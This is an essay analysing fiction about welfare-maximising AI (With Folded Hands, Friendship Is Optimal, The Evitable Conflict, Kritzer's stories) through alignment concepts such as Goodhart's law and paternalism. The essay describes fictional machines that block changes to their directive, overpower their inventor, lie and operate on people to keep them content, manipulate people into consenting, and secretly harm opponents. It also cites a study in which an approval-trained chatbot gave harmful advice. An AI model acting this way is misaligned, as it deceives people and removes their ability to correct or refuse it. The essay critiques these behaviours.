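Most reviewers have read the stories as hopeful. Weeks, in *Clarkesworld #100, January 2015*, called *Cat Pictures Please* the best evidence yet that nobody needs to fear the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Weeks may have been joking, and the story can't be evidence for this because Kritzer chose to make her search engine kind. Doris V. Sutherland, in Women Write About Comics' *How Naomi Kritzer’s Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, observes that the twist in the second story is that there is no twist, and praises Linnea for leaving the algorithms behind. The MetaFilter user jenfullmoon, who shared the story there in 2023, said the app "turns creepy, then beneficial/friendly".

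King is less comfortable with *Cat Pictures Please*. She reads it as expressing a hope that technology would develop a conscience and serve people, and thinks what people now know about technology has made that hope false. She also notices how helpless people look in the story without the machine. They look this way partly because the narrator is a search engine, which sees Bethany's debts and long emails but would see little of what she does well away from a screen.

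The sinister reading is stronger for *Cat Pictures Please*. If a stranger had read Bob's messages and secretly arranged for an acquaintance to catch him on a date, few people would call it charming, even if he ended up happy in Iowa. The hopeful reading suits Abelique better, since its users know that something is directing them and can stop whenever they like. Even that reading depends on luck, because the people behind the app happened to mean well.

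Kritzer deliberately chose the hopeful side. She told Strange Horizons in 2025 that cautionary tales have their place, but a depressing number of people miss their point, and she would rather imagine somewhat brighter futures that look achievable. The achievable part of Abelique is fairly modest. Margo says its biggest finding is that people are happier when they have a community, and that everyone already knew this.

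## Stories of machines built to keep people safe or satisfied

The AI behind Abelique tries to make people happier, but any user can delete the app. The machines in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* and Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* also pursue people's good, more or less as their makers asked, but they are far more powerful and nobody can switch them off.

### Robots that guard people from harm

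Williamson wrote his story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, worried that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. *Astounding Science Fiction* published it in 1947, and the editor Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*.

Underhill sells clumsy household robots in the town of Two Rivers. Then small, graceful black robots called humanoids open an agency there. A single brain on a distant planet controls them all, and they follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer free trials and ask people to sign over their property in return for complete service. Underhill refuses, but one of his salesmen quits, the bank calls in his loans, and humanoids are soon assisting the judges who handle his bankruptcy.

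At first his wife, Aurora, adores her humanoid. It cooks, cleans, does her hair and gives their daughter Gay her music lesson. A company that tested the humanoids on her for two weeks, as platforms often test changes to a feed, would have launched them. Later they stop her from cooking, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They take away her needles, her car, her sweets and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. She ends up in tears, asking whether the family can ever get rid of them.

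The directive lists three duties without ranking them. The humanoids put protection ahead of obedience whenever the two conflict, and almost every order carries some risk. *Perfect Servants*, a Troynovant essay on robot stories, compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are explicitly ranked. Asimov's robots must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They must obey orders unless doing so conflicts with that law, and they must protect themselves unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

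If preventing harm always outranks obedience, machines will rarely obey. Suppose instead that obeying an order counted 1 and a serious injury counted −10,000. If Aurora had a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad burn each time she cooked, letting her cook would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and she could keep her stove. If her son Frank had a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a bone in a football match, letting him play would score 1 − 10 = −9, and he would have to stay at home. The humanoids instead always choose the smaller risk, however much people want to take the larger one, so they refuse to supply even wooden building blocks because of the splinters.

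The humanoids also protect their directive. Aurora's lodger, Sledge, invented them after weapons based on his research had ruined his planet. He wanted machines that nobody could use for war or crime, so he built the central brain to block any change to its instructions. When he saw the results, he tried to give people the freedom to take risks, but the humanoids overpowered him and told him he had become as dangerous as any man.

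Sledge had given himself an exemption, under which the humanoids may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks. They ignore the exemption whenever he threatens the directive. Near the end, his last weapon fails and he collapses. A humanoid stands beside him and does nothing, because he is no longer a threat and the exemption applies again. It treats him only after he gives up the exemption. A rule against all uninvited help therefore also fails in some cases, since most people would want a stranger to help them in an emergency without being asked.

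### Cures for unhappiness

Although the directive does not mention happiness, Sledge meant the humanoids to ensure it, and they treat unhappiness as a fault to repair. They use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on people who cannot be happy under their care. One man crosses burning lava fields to kill Sledge and free humanity, but after an operation he lies in bed whispering that he likes the humanoids.

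The humanoids operate on Sledge as well. The next day he is cheerful and no longer knows that he invented them. A humanoid tells Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour, which made him imagine that he disliked the Prime Directive. Underhill realises that the humanoids have learned to lie to keep people contented.

On the drive home, the humanoid at the wheel asks Underhill whether he is happy. He is terrified, and replies that everything is wonderful and that they won't have to operate on him. The question is like a survey that severely punishes people for saying they are unhappy. If the humanoids believe his answer, they will wrongly include him in their claim to have made everybody happy.

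Many of the family's losses do not count as harm under the directive. When Sledge toured his planet, he found that the humanoids had left people with nothing to do. They had banned most active sports, and they had also banned science because laboratories can produce danger. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a machine drives whatever its objective omits down to the minimum.

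Nobody takes Gay's violin away, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as the humanoids, however hard she tries. Lifting the bans would not bring her back to it. Her despair isn't inevitable, though, since millions of people still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. Whether a perfect machine ruins an activity seems to depend on whether people do it to be the best or for some other reason.

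This is paternalism by Dworkin's definition, and mostly the hard kind, because Underhill knows the risks of driving and of wooden blocks. The humanoids present it as closer to the soft kind. They say that human beings cannot tell good from evil, and that Underhill proved this by trying to break the directive. This reasoning lets them treat any objection to their protection as evidence that the person needs it.

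### A game that satisfies people's values

Iceman published *Friendship Is Optimal* online in 2012, after readers of LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality, helped edit it. According to the story's fan-written TV Tropes page, which describes the plot in detail, one aim was to draw attention to AI safety. Iceman also wrote *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016).

Hanna runs a games studio and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. An AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down, and she fears that somebody else will build a worse one. When the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, she gives Princess Celestia, the AI that runs it, the single drive to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Celestia later invents uploading, which moves a person's mind permanently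 into the game and destroys the body.

Satisfying values is a much broader aim than preventing harm, and Celestia is extremely good at it. She knows each uploaded mind completely and builds a world to suit it. David, a lonely young man, gets a girlfriend and becomes a unicorn who has to learn magic from scratch, apparently because he values working things out for himself. Uploaded people never fall ill and don't have to grow old. Early arrivals include people with terminal illnesses and a girl escaping an abusive mother. Most residents are still not bored after hundreds of millions of years, partly because Celestia can remove boredom from those who want it gone.

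The objective's last words, "through friendship and ponies", restrict everything she offers, because she can count only satisfaction that comes by those means. A hypothetical man, Olaf, might love fishing and want to stay human.

| Outcome | How well it satisfies Olaf's values at the time (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| His present life | 4 |
| A better life as a human | 9 |
| Life as a pony | 5 |
| Life as a pony, once his values have changed | 10 |

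An AI whose only objective was to satisfy Olaf's values could give him the second outcome, and would gain just one more point by changing him. Celestia cannot choose the second outcome, so changing him gains her five. The phrase therefore limits where people can live and also gives her a stronger reason to alter them. Removing it would weaken that reason, but changing Olaf would still score 10, against 9 for the second outcome. To protect Olaf's present values, the objective would have to specify whether it counts the satisfaction of the man he is now or of the pony he could become.

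Lars's case in the story is like Olaf's. Lars, who helps launch uploading for the money, spends a miserable first month as a pony, then asks Celestia to change his brain so that he enjoys it. When he learns that he could have had this from the start, he asks why she didn't make him want it. She stares at him until he realises that she just did. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender used a similar strategy, giving up some clicks early in a session to get more later.

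### How consent becomes a target

Celestia may not upload or alter anyone without their spoken or written consent, and she may not coerce them, so she never uses force. But each agreement lets her satisfy a person's values far better, so she looks for whatever will make people agree. She tries to persuade David by using his failures with women. She gets Lars drunk at one of her centres, where a single virtual beer affects him so strongly that she seems to have put alcohol into his blood.

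Few courts or doctors would accept consent from someone who is drunk, but Hanna's rule requires only that the person say yes. In effect, the rule uses a recorded yes as a proxy for a free and informed choice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because an AI that knows human psychology thoroughly can get people to say yes without making such a choice.

Celestia can also change people's options. As more people upload, including those who do essential jobs, life outside gets worse. Suppose a nurse values staying at 6 and uploading at 5, so she stays. If half of her colleagues then upload and the value of staying falls to 4, she will upload too. The rule does not count this as coercion. Underhill was in a similar position, since he was free to refuse the humanoids' contract but could not go on selling androids in a town that no longer wanted them.

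The consent rule still gives people some protection. When the last man on Earth refuses to upload, Celestia lets him die unchanged, according to TV Tropes, whereas the humanoids would have operated on him.

Hanna could have written a stricter rule, requiring that people be sober, know the consequences and have time to think before they consent. But Celestia supplies most of the information they would use to decide. She rarely lies outright, but she misleads people by leaving things out. A rule requiring an independent person to confirm each consent would be harder to exploit, though Celestia could try to persuade that person too.

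The worst harm in the story falls on beings that Celestia's objective doesn't cover. After the last human dies, she turns the Earth into computers to run the game, then does the same to other planets and galaxies. She kills everything that does not meet the definition of "human" that Hanna gave her, including other intelligent species. One six-limbed species happens to meet it, so she persuades its members to upload. Her treatment of the species she kills is not paternalistic, because she isn't acting for their good, and a survey of her contented users would never reveal it.

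### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people would choose a life made of pleasant experiences. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that someone floating in a tank feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The person chooses a couple of years of experiences at a time and, once inside, believes the experiences are real. Other people can use the machine too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

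Nozick thought that most people would refuse, and that something besides how their lives feel must therefore matter to them. He gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality that human beings did not make. Nozick also imagined a machine that would first turn people into whoever they would like to be. He expected them to refuse that one too, because they want to live their own lives.

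He was arguing against hedonism, and hedonists have several replies. One is that the refusal shows only what people want, and people can want things that do them no good. Another is that people struggle to accept the terms of the example and keep worrying that the machine will break down. A third is that knowing the truth usually makes life go better, so people come to value it for itself, even in the one case where it would not help.

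People may also prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, and when he told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did.

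If people cared about reality above all, most of the students should have left each time. Attachment to a familiar life seems to explain part of the usual refusal, but not all of it, since about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives would have given up a familiar life to find out. The groups were small, and the students were imagining their choices.

This result counts against simple reactions to Celestia's world, whether favourable or unfavourable. A resident's gladness to be there and a reader's horror at the idea of going may both reflect attachment to the only life each now has.

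Celestia's world also differs from Nozick's machine. David really learns magic, since he could have failed. His girlfriend begins as a character in the game, but Celestia later gives her a mind of her own. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a virtual world can be as real and meaningful as life outside. If he is right, the residents are really doing things and making real friends. But they probably do not know what Celestia is doing to the rest of the universe, and if they knew, many might not want to live in a world that depended on it.

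### The endings under three accounts of welfare

Underhill is badly off on all three accounts of well-being, because he is frightened, gets little of what he wants, and has lost most of what an objective list would contain. Whether Sledge is well off after his operation, and whether Celestia's users are, depends on the account.

| Account of welfare | Sledge after surgery | Celestia's users |
|---|---|---|
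| Hedonism | Better off, if his contentment lasts | Very well off |
| Desire theory | Badly off if his earlier desires count | Well off by their present desires, less clearly by their original ones |
| Objective list | Badly off | Well off in friendship and achievement, badly off in knowledge |

A hedonist can object to Aurora's boredom and Underhill's terror, but the humanoids can remove both by operating. Once they have operated on everyone, a hedonist who counts only the amount of pleasure has little to object to. Mill, who thought some kinds of pleasure better than others, could still say that Sledge's blank cheerfulness is an inferior kind.

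On a desire theory, the difference between satisfying a desire and removing it matters a great deal. Sledge wanted people to be free, and the humanoids removed that desire without satisfying any of it. Lars's case is harder to judge. He says he would have refused to upload if he had known what Celestia would do, so his informed desires at the time were against it, but his present desires are in favour. Carroll and colleagues describe the same conflict in their example of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist.

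An objective-list theorist can most easily object to the humanoids, because they take away knowledge, achievement and control over one's own life. But the theorist must also say what belongs on the list, and a machine that enforced it could make Gay keep playing the violin on the grounds that achievement is good for her.

### Readers who like the second ending

Critics have mostly read Williamson's ending as a nightmare. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the novel's conclusion as chilling and Williamson's later humanoids novel as more hopeful. Iceman's ending has divided readers. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, some took the story as wish fulfilment until others explained that it was meant as cosmic horror.

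They had reasons for liking it. Unlike most people outside, the residents are healthy, have friends and get much of what they care about. The likely alternatives in the story are also worse. Another programmer accidentally makes an AI that prepares to release a plague to fix everyone's face in something like a smile, and Celestia stops it. There are hints that Hanna roughly foresaw what Celestia would do and preferred it to such an outcome.

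A post about *Friendship is Optimal* on a forum for the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting, says that humanity in the story is absurdly lucky compared with others who experiment carelessly with such AIs, because most people go on existing as recognisable minds with their values satisfied. The post still says that tighter rules on consent and some ethical constraints would be better. People discussing AI alignment have also used the story as an example of an objective that is almost right.

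Readers can agree that Celestia's users fare well inside her computers and still think that building her was a catastrophe, because of how she got them there and how many other beings died to make room for the computers.

### Welfare in place of engagement

If a company could measure people's welfare, ranking posts by it would probably be better than ranking them by engagement. The ranking would take users' lost sleep into account, and proposals to train chatbots on users' long-term well-being are appealing for the same reason. The machines in the stories also do some good that no engagement-based feed would be designed to do. Celestia takes in the dying, and Sledge at first believed that his humanoids had ended war and poverty.

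A machine that aims at welfare has less reason to respect a refusal than one that aims at engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's best defence is to stay away, which deprives the company of the engagement it wants. The humanoids conclude that a person who wants to get away from them is unhappy and needs treatment. Celestia responds to a refusal by trying another argument. Neither needs the user's attention, money or anything similar, so users have nothing to bargain with.

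In Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy in 2052, so discreetly that people hardly notice their control. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, discovers that the Machines have been making small errors that damage people and firms belonging to a movement against them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended Asimov's First Law from individual human beings to humanity as a whole. They have decided that humanity needs them, so they harm their opponents slightly and keep quiet about it to avoid anger and resistance.

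Byerley is horrified at first. Calvin replies that human beings never controlled their own future, because economic forces and the limits of the Earth's resources decided it for them. That is partly true, but those forces do not single out the people who object to them, as the Machines do. The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the Machines misjudged what was good for humanity, the results would look like any other small error, and the people best placed to object would already have lost their influence.

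All these machines protect their objective from the people it is supposed to serve. Promoting welfare does not require this. A company could rank posts by its best measure of users' welfare, tell users what the measure was, let them switch it off, and change it when they complained. The measure would still have gaps, but users could point them out and leave in the meantime.

### What a story can show

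A story can work as a counterexample. Anyone who thinks "serve, obey and guard from harm" is a safe instruction has to explain what a robot should do when Aurora asks for a sharp knife, because the instruction does not settle it. Readers can check this whether or not humanoids could ever exist. They can also check that a rule requiring only a yes is satisfied even when the person agreeing is drunk.

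Kirkus Reviews admires the "remorseless logic" of Williamson's story, but one step is weak. Surgery that erases a man's memories and knowledge looks like harm, so a machine could have interpreted the same directive as forbidding it. The story shows only that the directive can lead to a horrible result.

Stories are almost useless for estimating how likely such a result is. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned against treating them as though they had happened. Authors choose outcomes that make good reading, and there would have been little plot if the humanoids had let Aurora keep her knives. Detail also misleads, because it makes a plot more vivid but less likely. If the plot of *Friendship Is Optimal* depended on four events, each with an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, it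 would have about a 6% chance of coming true. Failure in general could still be likely, since many other plots could end just as badly.

Both stories also assume that somebody gives a machine one sentence to follow and can never revise it. Companies train their systems with many reward signals and often change those signals, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. A modern chatbot would understand that a request to keep the children safe does not mean confiscating their football. But Celestia understands human morality very well and still pursues only the aim Hanna gave her. Understanding what people mean helps only if a system's training also leads it to act on that understanding. Testing whether it does requires experiments. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on users' approval, it wrote about users' well-being in its reasoning but gave them harmful advice.
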